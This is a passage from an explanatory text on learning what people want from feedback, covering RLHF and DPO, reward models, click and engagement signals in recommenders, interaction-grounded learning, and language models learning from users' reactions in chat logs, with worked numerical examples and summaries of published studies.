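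Knox and colleagues compared these two robots in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with simulated people whose preferences followed regret. The robots performed equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted which robot would do better, based on whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. Adding examples in which the task had ended and nothing more happened brought the highest value in each state closer to 0, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

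Even a perfectly learned advantage goes out of date when the environment changes, as do other rewards with a potential added. For example, after the ground dries, the stored −6 still penalizes the short path.

### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

Developers of language models face the same choice between inferring a reward and changing the policy. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each answer y given a prompt x. The feedback is usually explicit, because developers ask people to choose the better of two answers.

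In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model r on these choices. They assume that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

which is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options. They then train the language model to write answers with high rewards, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref. The procedure infers a function that explains people's choices, so it belongs with the inference methods. But it usually produces a single function instead of a range of possibilities with probabilities, and it scores answers, which is narrower than describing what people want from the world.

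Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. If the language model were already the best possible one for some reward r, then r would have to satisfy

r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Here β sets the size of the penalty, not how reliably people choose. Developers substitute this expression into the formula for people's choices, where the constant cancels, and adjust the language model until it predicts those choices well. They don't train a separate reward model or have the language model write new answers for a reward model to score.

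The two approaches overlap, because any policy trained from a known starting point implies a reward. When the delivery robot updated its policy, the probability of taking the wet path went from 0.5 to 0.27, and that of the dry path from 0.5 to 0.73. With β = 1, this implies that the wet path's reward relative to the dry path's is ln(0.27 / 0.5) − ln(0.73 / 0.5) = −1, which is the value of the frown the robot started with. Conversely, a language model's developers still have to update a policy to optimise a reward they have inferred. The practical test is whether the learned reward gives useful information about cases that nobody has given feedback on.

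Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this by training both kinds of reward model from the same language models and the same data. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. An implicit one uses the probabilities of the answer's words, as in DPO. In one test, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked them correctly every time, but the implicit ones did so only about 2% of the time.

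An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing. Making one wording more probable can make other wordings of the same answer less probable, so the implicit models had learned to prefer certain words, much as the delivery robot had learned to avoid a turning. But the gap between implicit and explicit models depends on what changes between training and testing. When Razin and colleagues trained models on general conversation and tested them on mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better.

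### Why an extra step can help

In theory, training a reward model first shouldn't help. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and training finds the best solution in each case, using a reward model produces the same policy as updating the policy directly. All the information comes from people's choices, and a reward model can lose some of it but can't add any.

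In practice, learning a reward model first often does help. Swamy and colleagues trained language models to summarise posts in two ways, using the same starting model, human choices and training algorithm. The version that wrote new summaries and ranked them with a reward model did better than the one that learned directly from the choices. A reward model could also improve a language model that had already finished DPO on the same choices. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for which the model wrote new summaries made almost no difference, so the number of new summaries doesn't seem to explain the gain.

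Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that recognising a good result is often simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a system can learn the reward by seeing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without going through a wall. To learn the policy directly, it needs examples that show the right direction at every junction. Similarly, "wet ground is worth −10" is shorter than a list of what to do at every fork in town. In support of this explanation, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the language model.

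Razin and colleagues cast doubt on part of this account. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are believed to be much harder to find than to check. Implicit reward models recognised 99.3% of new cases correctly, slightly more than explicit ones, but produced no correct routes. A policy can therefore learn to check answers without learning to generate them, so the difficulty of generating can't be the general reason why implicit rewards are less accurate. Reliance on particular words better explains Razin and colleagues' results. Each explanation could be true for different tasks, and neither group tested the other's explanation on its own data.

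Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out when each procedure should win if human choices are unlimited. The answer depends on what the two models are able to represent:

| | The reward model can represent the true reward | It can't |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy can represent the best behaviour** | Equally good | DPO is as good or better |
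| **It can't** | The reward model is as good or better | Either may win |

The same pattern appeared when each part of a small language model was limited by freezing some of its layers. Developers should therefore be wary of adding a weak reward model, since the language model will optimise for that model's mistakes.

With limited data, a reward model has an advantage if people care about only a few things. Suppose an answer has d measurable features and k of them matter. In a simplified task with two-word answers, Shi and colleagues proved that the error of a suitable reward model shrinks in proportion to k · ln(d) / n, where n is the number of choices, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d / n. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the first expression is 345 / n and the second is 1,000 / n, although the proof leaves out constants that could change the ratio. DPO loses the benefit because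 the policy has to account, at each word, for how good the rest of the answer is likely to be. That depends on what the original language model tends to write as well as on what people want, so the policy has to fit something complicated even when the reward is simple. The proof uses a fitting method that is too slow for large problems, and the guarantee for a practical method is weaker. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 choices, reward models did better than DPO as data became scarcer.

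These experiments used language models of at most a few billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and relied on people's explicit choices. Implicit feedback is noisier but often more plentiful, so it is hard to say which approach would work better with it.

### Correcting mistakes, computing and assumptions

Inference makes some mistakes easier to undo. Suppose the person later mentions that they had been frowning at their phone. The robot can remove that frown from its evidence, and its belief returns to 0.5. A directly trained robot could reverse a single training step just as easily. But after a thousand more steps, it would have to repeat its training without the frown, because each step depended on the policy at the time. The person can also read and correct a belief that they dislike wet ground. This advantage mostly disappears when the reward is a large neural network,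 which is as hard to read as a policy.

Inferring what people want takes more computation than updating the policy directly. A policy-gradient step for the delivery robot takes a few multiplications. An inference over ten features, each with five possible weights, has to consider 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, utility functions, and may have to plan a route under each one to predict how a person would react. Researchers use approximations to avoid this, but direct updates may still make sense for a cheap robot with a slow processor.

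Direct learning also relies on a model of the person, because it assumes that a frown counts as −1 for the last action. The dog trainers in MacGlashan and colleagues' study didn't fit that model. A misread frown does less damage in direct learning, though, because it misleads the robot only about one fork, while a wrong inference about what the person wants misleads it about every puddle in town.

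### Helping without knowing the goal

Arguably, many systems don't need to infer what people want. A robot that works in one kitchen, with the same few people and plenty of reactions, can learn what to do at each point without inferring their goals. If several utility functions would lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen, the robot doesn't need to choose between them. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot learned to follow a ball in less time than most designers would need to list possible goals.

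A robot can help a person without trying to identify their goal, by increasing what they are able to do. Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed this in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* in 2020. Empowerment measures how much influence someone's actions have over what happens next. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person can bring about. Suppose someone carrying a heavy box stands in a hallway with three closed doors. With their hands full, they can only stay where they are, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a robot opens all three doors, they can stay or enter any of the three rooms, so their empowerment rises to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The robot has helped without guessing which room they want.

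This approach needs neither a list of possible goals nor a model of how people choose. It suits situations where the person is capable, their goal is unclear and something is in their way. When the goal is obvious, a robot that infers it can do more, such as carry the box.

People also don't always want more options. Someone who closes a gate at the top of the stairs to protect a toddler has removed an option, and a robot that tries to increase the number of options would reopen it. The measure gives the same weight to a room the person needs and one they will never enter. It can also favour one person over another. For example, holding a lift for someone on the third floor makes it unavailable to everyone else.

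Measuring empowerment does little to help the delivery robot. The person at the window can do much the same things whichever path the robot takes, so their empowerment hardly changes, and the frown isn't part of the measure. To find out whether to cross the wet ground, the robot still has to learn from the person's reaction.

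## Can clicks and viewing time reveal what people value?

Recommender systems have far more data on people's reactions than any household robot, but most of it is clicks, viewing times and return visits, which companies call engagement. A typical system predicts how likely a person is to engage with each item and puts the most likely ones at the top. People also click out of habit, impulse or curiosity, so the top items aren't always the ones they value.

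### Why a click is weak evidence

People click more on search results near the top of the page, even when results lower down are better. Joachims and colleagues measured this position bias by tracking people's eye movements. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, credit such work with improving the way search engines rank results. A simple correction separates looking from choosing:

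P(click) = P(the person looks at the result) × P(the person clicks, having looked)

Suppose 10% of people click on the top result and 4% click on the fifth. If everyone looks at the top result but only 20% look at the fifth, then 20% of the people who see the fifth result click on it, twice the rate for the top result. A system that ranked by raw clicks would leave the better result in fifth place, where few people would see it. Dividing clicks by the number of people who looked corrects for this, but the correction is too small if people also click on the top result because they trust the ranking.

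A click also depends on what else was on offer. If someone reads the first two results, skips them and clicks on the third, they probably expected it to be better. This doesn't show that the third was any good, or how it compares with the fourth, which they may not have seen. Clicks are therefore better evidence for comparing the items a person looked at than for scoring any single item.

The absence of a click is even harder to interpret, and it can mislead inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose an app shows someone ten cooking videos and they watch two. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the value of watching a cooking video relative to scrolling past is ln(2/8) ≈ −1.4, which implies that they prefer to scroll past. But if they noticed only three of the videos, they watched two and skipped one, so the value is ln(2/1) ≈ +0.7, which implies that they prefer to watch. A system that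 infers preferences from logs therefore needs to estimate what people paid attention to.

People also click on things they don't like. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of news readers by Lu and colleagues, in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Viewing time is unreliable too, because it depends on the page's length and readability. Clicking habits also differ between people. In a study by Beel and colleagues, older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, so a click from an older user may be weaker evidence of interest.

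### The inversion problem

Correcting for position and attention gives a better estimate of what people choose, but people may not be glad of their choices. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. The system's goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, but its data record only behaviour, so it has to infer the mental state from that behaviour.

Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner likes crisps but can't stop once a bag is open, so they have always bought a few small bags. The pantry detects that the crisps are disappearing and keeps ordering large bags. More data would help it predict how many crisps the owner will eat, but not whether they wish they had eaten fewer. Similarly, a submarine's sonar can't locate an object from the time an echo takes to return without a theory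 of how sound travels through water. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that interpreting clicks also requires a theory, in this case of how wants and habits produce behaviour, even though clicks seem easier to interpret.

An audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues compared how the feed ranked posts with which posts users said they wanted to see. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by White friends for White users, and the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. But users said they valued both groups' posts about equally.

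Kleinberg and colleagues argue that people scroll through a feed almost automatically, which makes them favour their own group more than they would on reflection. The feed then learns this bias from their clicks. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, didn't show the same pattern. That comparison is only suggestive, because the two systems differ in other ways, but time pressure also seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment.

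One remedy is to compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article is nearly automatic, while reading it to the end or writing a comment is more deliberate. If many people click on a topic but few finish the articles, the clicks probably overstate how much they value it. Giving more weight to deliberate behaviour reduces the bias but may not remove it, because even a comment can be impulsive. Another remedy is to survey a small number of users about what they were glad to have seen, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and use that relationship to infer what similar users value from their logs. This works only if the relationship is the same in the larger group.

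These remedies assume that people's deliberate judgements are the ones to trust. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and accept that nobody can measure true preferences. Defining preferences this way is a normative choice, as are the assumptions needed to infer any utility function. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches sitcoms every evening may lack self-control. Or they may enjoy the sitcoms, and have asked for documentaries because they want to be the sort of person who watches them.

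### When more use means less utility

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person as two selves, one reflective and one impulsive. The reflective self, whose utility represents what the person wants, decides whether to open the app. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide whether to stop.

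Four numbers describe the person and the feed:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the person could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

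On average, the reflective self wants 1 / (1 − q) items. After that, each item has a probability p of leading to another, which adds p / (1 − p) items that the person watches without benefit. If the person opens the app, their average utility from the session is therefore

(v − W) / (1 − q) − W · p / (1 − p)

The table shows four feeds for someone with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | Items wanted | Extra items watched on impulse | Session length | Utility |
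|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Better suited to the person (q = 0.89, p = 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

The better-suited feed and the more tempting one both lengthen the average session from 5 items to 9, but the better-suited feed raises the person's utility to 9, while the more tempting one reduces it to 1. A platform that judged feeds by session length would consider them equally good. That would encourage it to make the feed even more tempting, and the reflective self would stop opening the app because it expects a utility of −4. Kleinberg and colleagues use the model to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. The platform in the model wants only to make its users happy, so the harm comes from misreading their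 behaviour. A platform that earns money from viewing time has less reason to correct the mistake.

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve this problem by itself. Even a version that allows for an impulsive self can't distinguish the two feeds, because an average session of nine items fits either one. It needs another kind of evidence, such as a survey or the person's decision to come back.

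### What return visits add

Return visits are useful in this model because only the reflective self decides to open the app. Suppose that each day the person has something else to do, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. They open the app only if they expect it to be worth more than the alternative.

| Feed | Days with a visit | Items per visit | Items per day, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
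| Original | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Better suited to the person | 90% | 9 | 8.1 |
| More tempting | 10% | 9 | 0.9 |

The more tempting feed nearly doubles the length of each visit but reduces total viewing by almost two thirds. A platform could distinguish it from the better-suited feed by counting visits over several months. A one-week trial might be too short, because people need time to learn what to expect from a changed feed. Maghakian and colleagues mention that some recommenders, following work by Wu and colleagues, already use the time between visits as a sign of satisfaction.

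However, people open apps out of habit or because of a notification. If the impulsive self can open the app, frequent visits may be further evidence of temptation. A person may also keep returning to an app they dislike because their friends use it. Experiments in which people stop using a platform test its value more directly. Kleinberg and colleagues cite two in which people who gave up social media didn't seem less happy, and some seemed happier. These experiments measured the effect of leaving the whole platform, so they don't show how much of that effect was due to the ranking.

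### Learning what a signal means

Designers who combine several signals have to decide how much weight to give each one. Facebook once gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, and later gave more weight to comments. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a system to learn what the signals mean without a designer assigning their values.

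At each step the system receives a context x, such as facts about the person, and chooses an action a, such as a video to show. It then receives feedback y, a list of measurements whose meaning isn't specified. The reward r is 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 if not, but the system never receives it. The system has to learn a policy π and a decoder ψ, which turns feedback into an estimated reward.

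The method assumes that a person's feedback depends only on whether they are satisfied, not on who they are or what the system did.

The system begins by acting at random and recording the feedback. It can't simply look for the decoder and policy with the highest estimated reward, because a decoder that treats all feedback as satisfaction would always win. Instead, it looks for the pair that most outperforms random behaviour:

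V(π, ψ) − V(π_random, ψ)

V(π, ψ) is the average estimated reward under policy π. If the independence assumption holds, this difference equals

[V(π) − V(π_random)] × [average of ψ when satisfied − average of ψ when not satisfied]

V(π) is the true average reward. The first bracket measures how much better the policy is than chance, and the second measures how well the decoder recognises satisfaction. The system observes only their product, which is also positive if both are negative. In that case, the system has learned to dissatisfy people, and its decoder classifies their dissatisfaction as satisfaction.

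To see how it avoids this, imagine a service with ten kinds of video. Each person likes only one kind, which the system can work out from the context. People swipe right when they are satisfied and left when they aren't, but the system doesn't know what the swipes mean. Choosing videos at random satisfies people 10% of the time.

| Decoder | Best policy according to the decoder | Estimated reward | Estimated reward of random choices | Difference |
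|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right means satisfied | Always shows the kind the person likes | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Left means satisfied | Never shows the kind the person likes | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The system picks the correct decoder because random choices rarely satisfy people. With only two kinds of video, random choices would satisfy people half the time, so both differences would be 0.5 and the system couldn't tell the decoders apart.

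A system can work out what feedback means from how much its own choices can change that feedback. Sorting the feedback into groups wouldn't be enough. Xie and colleagues describe a system that guesses the identity of handwritten digits and gets a picture of a digit in reply. One particular digit, say 7, means the guess was right, and any of the other nine, equally often, means it was wrong. While the system guesses at random, all ten digits appear equally often, so their frequencies don't show which one means "right". But the system can learn to make 7 appear every time by guessing correctly, while guessing wrong every time makes each of the other digits appear only one time in nine.

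In one experiment, a system learned to recognise handwritten digits without being told what its feedback meant. It saw a picture of a 1 after a correct guess and a picture of a 0 after a wrong one. After 60,000 random guesses, it identified 82% of new digits correctly. A learner that was told whether each guess was right reached 86%, and one that was given the correct answers reached 91%. Having to work out what the feedback meant therefore lowered accuracy by only four percentage points, although pictures of ones and zeros are much easier to tell apart than human reactions.

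### Feedback that depends on the action

The independence assumption often fails because people react to what the system did as well as to whether they liked it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person in a brain scanner who thinks of a number while a computer tries to guess it. When the guess appears on a screen, the scan records the person's response to seeing that number as well as to whether it matches.

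The original method can fail completely in such cases. Suppose the feedback is the digit the computer guessed if it was wrong, and the next digit up if it was right (with 0 following 9). If the person is equally likely to think of any digit, perfect guessing and random guessing both produce each feedback digit 10% of the time, so the difference between them is zero for every decoder. But always guessing 1 produces feedback of 1 in 90% of cases. A decoder that treats 1 as satisfaction gives this useless policy a difference of 0.8 from random guessing, so the system would rank it above perfect guessing.

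Xie and colleagues solve this by considering each action separately. They assume that once the action and the person's satisfaction are known, the feedback doesn't depend on the context. For instance, when the computer guesses 4, the feedback is either 4 or 5, and it varies with the context only because 4 is the right guess in some contexts and not in others. The system therefore looks for a prediction from the context and a decoding of the feedback that rise and fall together.

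This reveals two groups of responses but not which group means "satisfied". To tell them apart, the system needs to know that some baseline way of choosing that action is usually wrong, or usually right. If a random guess of 4 is right only 10% of the time, the rarer response, 5, must mean success. Xie and colleagues proved that, given such a baseline and a few other conditions, their method learns a policy close to the best one. They also tested it on standard classification tasks and on a simulated version of the number-guessing game that used real brain scans.

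### Feedback that depends on the person

In recommender systems, the larger problem is that people show what they like in different ways. One person presses "like" on everything they enjoy, while another never presses it but sends good videos to a friend. Maghakian and colleagues therefore let feedback vary from person to person, but assume that each person reacts in the same way to everything they like.

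This rules out comparing feedback across people. Instead, the system predicts which item it showed, using only who the person was and how they reacted. Suppose it shows someone one of ten videos at random. They like only one, which they would send to a friend, and they wouldn't react to the others. If they send the video, the probability that it was the one they like rises from 0.1 to 1. If they don't react, the probability of each of the other nine rises only from 0.1 to 0.11.

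Under this rule, a person wasn't indifferent to an item if their feedback more than doubles the probability that it was the one the system showed. The rule works if people are indifferent to most randomly chosen items and their feedback always reveals whether they are indifferent. Even a common reaction can count, but only if it depends on the item. Someone who scrolls away quickly from everything gives the system no information by doing so.

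The doubling rule doesn't show whether a person loves a video or hates it, because hiding a hated video produces the same jump in probability. When Maghakian and colleagues used only two reward values on real data, the system sometimes learned to maximise obviously negative feedback. They added a third value, so that the rewards could represent satisfaction, indifference or dissatisfaction, and specified that one signal, such as a dislike button, was always negative. A designer therefore has to interpret at least one signal, but doesn't have to weigh all of them against one another.

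They tested both versions on logs of millions of interactions with an image recommender that serves hundreds of millions of people. The table compares the two versions with the recommender's existing reward, which engineers had designed by hand from several signals.

| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reward values | +0.5% | −5% | +34% |
| Three reward values | +7% | +3% | +7% |

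The results suggest that the three-value version performed about as well as the hand-designed reward. The paper concludes that it performed better, but the margins of error include no change on all three measures. Matching the hand-designed reward is still useful because it could save engineers a lot of trial and error. The three-value version did better against a policy trained only to get clicks, with about 30% fewer dislikes and slightly more clicks. These figures are right only if the paper measured both policies against the same baseline, which is unclear from its description. The researchers also didn't know which users were really satisfied, so they judged success by clicks, likes and dislikes, even though the original problem was how to interpret those signals.

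They also simulated readers of five American news outlets, using real posts and reactions from Facebook in 2016. Policies that maximised emoji reactions or comments served some groups of readers much worse than others. Rewarding comments increased dissatisfaction among readers of three of the outlets, while the new method worked about equally well for readers of all five. But they had to estimate the simulated readers' satisfaction partly from the same reactions. They also told the system that an angry reaction was always negative, though someone may react angrily to a report of corruption and still be glad to have read it.

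This example also shows where the independence assumption fails, since people react differently to a report of corruption and a joke even if they value both. But researchers can't let feedback depend on the person and the item without any restrictions, because a reaction might then reflect only who the person was and what they saw, and give no further information about whether they liked it.

### A guarantee for personal feedback

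Maghakian and colleagues didn't prove how quickly their method learns. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave the first such guarantee in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. They proved that regret, the total reward a system loses by not following the best policy from the start, grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T interactions. The average loss per interaction therefore shrinks towards zero, but reducing the bound on it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many interactions.

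Zhang and colleagues had to change how the system decides whether someone was satisfied, because with a strict threshold, a tiny error in an estimated probability can change the reward from 0 to 1. They replaced the threshold with a gradual slope, so small errors have small effects. The slope may undervalue some actions, but if the probabilities are right, it gives the best action its full reward, so the best policy still ranks first.

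When feedback depended on the digit, the better algorithm classified handwritten digits with 90.3% accuracy using the slope and 89.4% using a threshold. This is weak evidence that the slope helps in practice, because there were only four runs and their results varied by about four percentage points. In another test, the system learned from written reactions alone to choose the best of five answers to a question. A language model wrote those reactions after being told whether to act satisfied or dissatisfied, and real users are seldom so consistent. The guarantee covers only two reward values, so it doesn't apply to the three-value version that worked best on the image recommender.

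Interaction-grounded learning also can't guarantee that the hidden reward is what people value. It finds something that the system's choices can influence and that shows up in people's reactions. In the pantry example, that could be temptation. If the owner reacts to crisps the same way they react to food they are glad to have, the system will learn to supply crisps even though it follows the method correctly.

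### Telling the feed what to show

People can avoid some of this guesswork by telling the system what they want, and apps have long had buttons for this. According to Meta's *User Control* page, pressing "Not interested" informs its recommendation systems, and hiding a Facebook post trains them to show fewer like it. But a button press reveals little about why the person pressed it. Someone who hides a video of a flood may object to the subject, the footage or the account that posted it.

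In 2026, people could use words to tell some apps what they wanted to see. On October 13, Facebook began letting users add or remove interests by typing to a chatbot, as Hutchinson reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026). On Threads, another Meta app, people can make requests in public posts, and each request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Instagram has extended its topic controls to the main feed. But Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* expresses doubt that Meta will give up much control, because the company wants people to spend more time in its apps.

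These requests are explicit feedback, and they can conflict with what people do next. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The feed keeps showing content about the illness even after the results turn out to be reassuring. The person can now ask it to stop, but Meta combines such requests with its existing signals, so later clicks might outweigh them.

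Suppose the request makes the app 95% sure that the person doesn't want these videos, and they then open three of them. If the app assumes that people who want the videos are three times as likely to open one as people who don't, its confidence falls to 41%, and it may start recommending them again. But the three clicks may have had a single cause, such as an alarming headline that drew the first click, which then led to the other two. If the app counted them as one click, it would still be 86% sure.

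Arguably, the platform also shouldn't treat the request as evidence at all. Someone who asks a friend to hide the crisps expects to be tempted, so they aren't predicting that they won't eat any. They want the friend to keep the crisps hidden even if they later go looking for them. Trattner similarly argues that if a person pauses or removes a topic, the platform should respect that for the stated period unless the person deliberately changes it. If they make a milder request to "show less", the platform could still adapt to what they do.

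European law doesn't settle the question. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them, and the largest platforms must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that feedback have lasting effects, but they are voluntary. Trattner suggests testing whether a topic returns too soon after someone excludes it, and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often.

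Such tests would show whether platforms keep their promises, but not how long a promise should last. A three-day limit suits someone following a football tournament, but not someone who has asked to see no more about an illness. A permanent promise could outlast the reason for it, since people forget their settings and their interests change. The app could ask whether the person still wants the topic excluded, but asking would bring up the illness again.

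## What can a language model learn from ordinary conversations?

Few people stop to rate a chatbot's answers, but what they do next is often evidence of whether an answer helped. Like a click on a feed, it usually has more than one explanation:

| What the user does | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | The answer missed the point | They have changed their mind |
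| Complains or corrects the answer | Something is wrong with it | They want something most people wouldn't |
| Says thanks | The answer helped | They are being polite |
| Edits a draft | It didn't suit them | The facts have changed since they asked |
| Copies the answer | It is useful | They want to show a colleague a mistake |
| Leaves | They have what they need | They have given up |
| Keeps their eyes or mouse on an answer | They like it | They find it hard to follow |

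*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Developers could use this message in three ways. They could have the system infer a preference and store it in words, such as "this user wants vegan recipes". They could train a reward model on the message, which might then score vegan recipes higher. Or they could update the language model's policy directly, which might make it suggest vegan recipes to everyone who asks about pasta.

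Most of the systems below learn from whatever users happen to write or do. Unlike the teaching model that earned a curiosity reward, they don't try to draw preferences out of people.

### When people react to an answer

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS users were on a website for comparing chatbots, so many had come to test the models. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations, looking for praise and four kinds of dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

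Feedback was most common late in a conversation. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. Most of the feedback was negative, presumably because people who are happy with an answer leave or ask about something else. Much of the feedback in logs of long conversations therefore comes from people whose requests were going badly.

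Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify messages from all of WildChat. About 27% tried a request again and included some feedback, 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and only 1% gave praise. The rest were first messages or new requests.

Labels like these contain errors. Liu and colleagues asked a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to find the feedback in their fully labelled conversations. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

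Praise was also a poor guide to good behaviour. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read these requests and found that users tended to praise a model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. Some LMSYS users praised a model to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some answers to inappropriate requests.

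### Why complaints helped on short questions but not on hard ones

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each answer that had drawn a complaint, one that took the complaint into account and one that answered the original request from scratch. The researchers then trained two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to respond to the original request with one kind of replacement or the other. This updates the policy without a reward model.

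They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions with follow-ups, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the scores after training on replacements for WildChat answers:

| Training | Short questions, Vicuna | Short questions, Mistral | Hard questions, Vicuna | Hard questions, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
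| Replacements written without the complaint | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replacements written with the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped both models on short questions and hurt both on hard ones. With LMSYS conversations, it helped Vicuna on short questions, made no difference to Mistral, and again hurt both on hard questions. On hard questions, the models did at least as well when they learned from replacements for randomly chosen answers as when they learned from replacements for answers that users had complained about.

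Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training on the model's failures may improve easy tasks without helping on much harder ones. Or the training may have taught the models to guess what users want but haven't asked for. If someone asks for a plot and then complains that the vertical axis has no label, the model learns to add a label unprompted. Guessing is useful when requests are vague, but WildBench requests tend to spell out what the user wants, and a model that guesses may follow them less closely.

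A third explanation is that many complaints are personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to decide which negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 48% passed. Liu and colleagues' models learned from complaints without this filter, so they could have learned to apply one person's preferences to everyone.

### Can a language model tell that an answer has improved?

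Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest, because the language models that grade answers often miss the improvement. They took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, each with a different kind of error. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts lost its condition, so it would delete every account. A large model and a small one then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without feedback that explained how to fix the error. The large model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it, while the small one fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without it.

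Less specific feedback also helped. In a smaller test, saying only that something was wrong raised the success rate by 3 to 10 percentage points, while explaining the solution raised it by 9 to 32 points.

The pattern was similar for 1,000 pieces of real feedback. The large model addressed the user's complaint in 89% of cases when it was shown the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. For the small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. But when only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, a strong language model judging the two answers chose that one 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, counting ties as misses. Judges often preferred changes of style to corrections, and they did worse on problems that a similar model couldn't fix by itself.

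These results support using a complaint to repair the answer it refers to. The evidence is weaker for real feedback than for planted errors, because human annotators often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a real complaint had been resolved. That check also measured whether the answer did what the user had requested, which favours a model that was given the request.

Biased grading could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result, since judges may miss more improvements on harder questions. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers rather than training a model on the feedback. A complaint can improve one user's answer and still be bad training data for a model that serves everyone.

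### What an uncopied answer says about the user

Most users don't complain or give praise, so developers have to decide how to interpret answers that got no reaction. Wang and colleagues point out that users may like an answer without copying it, especially in casual conversation. Their method, ImplicitRM, accounts for this when training a reward model on signals such as clicks, copies and skips.

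For each answer, ImplicitRM estimates two probabilities: y, that the user liked it, and t, that the user was disposed to copy an answer they liked. If the user didn't copy the answer, the probability that they liked it anyway is

P(liked | not copied) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

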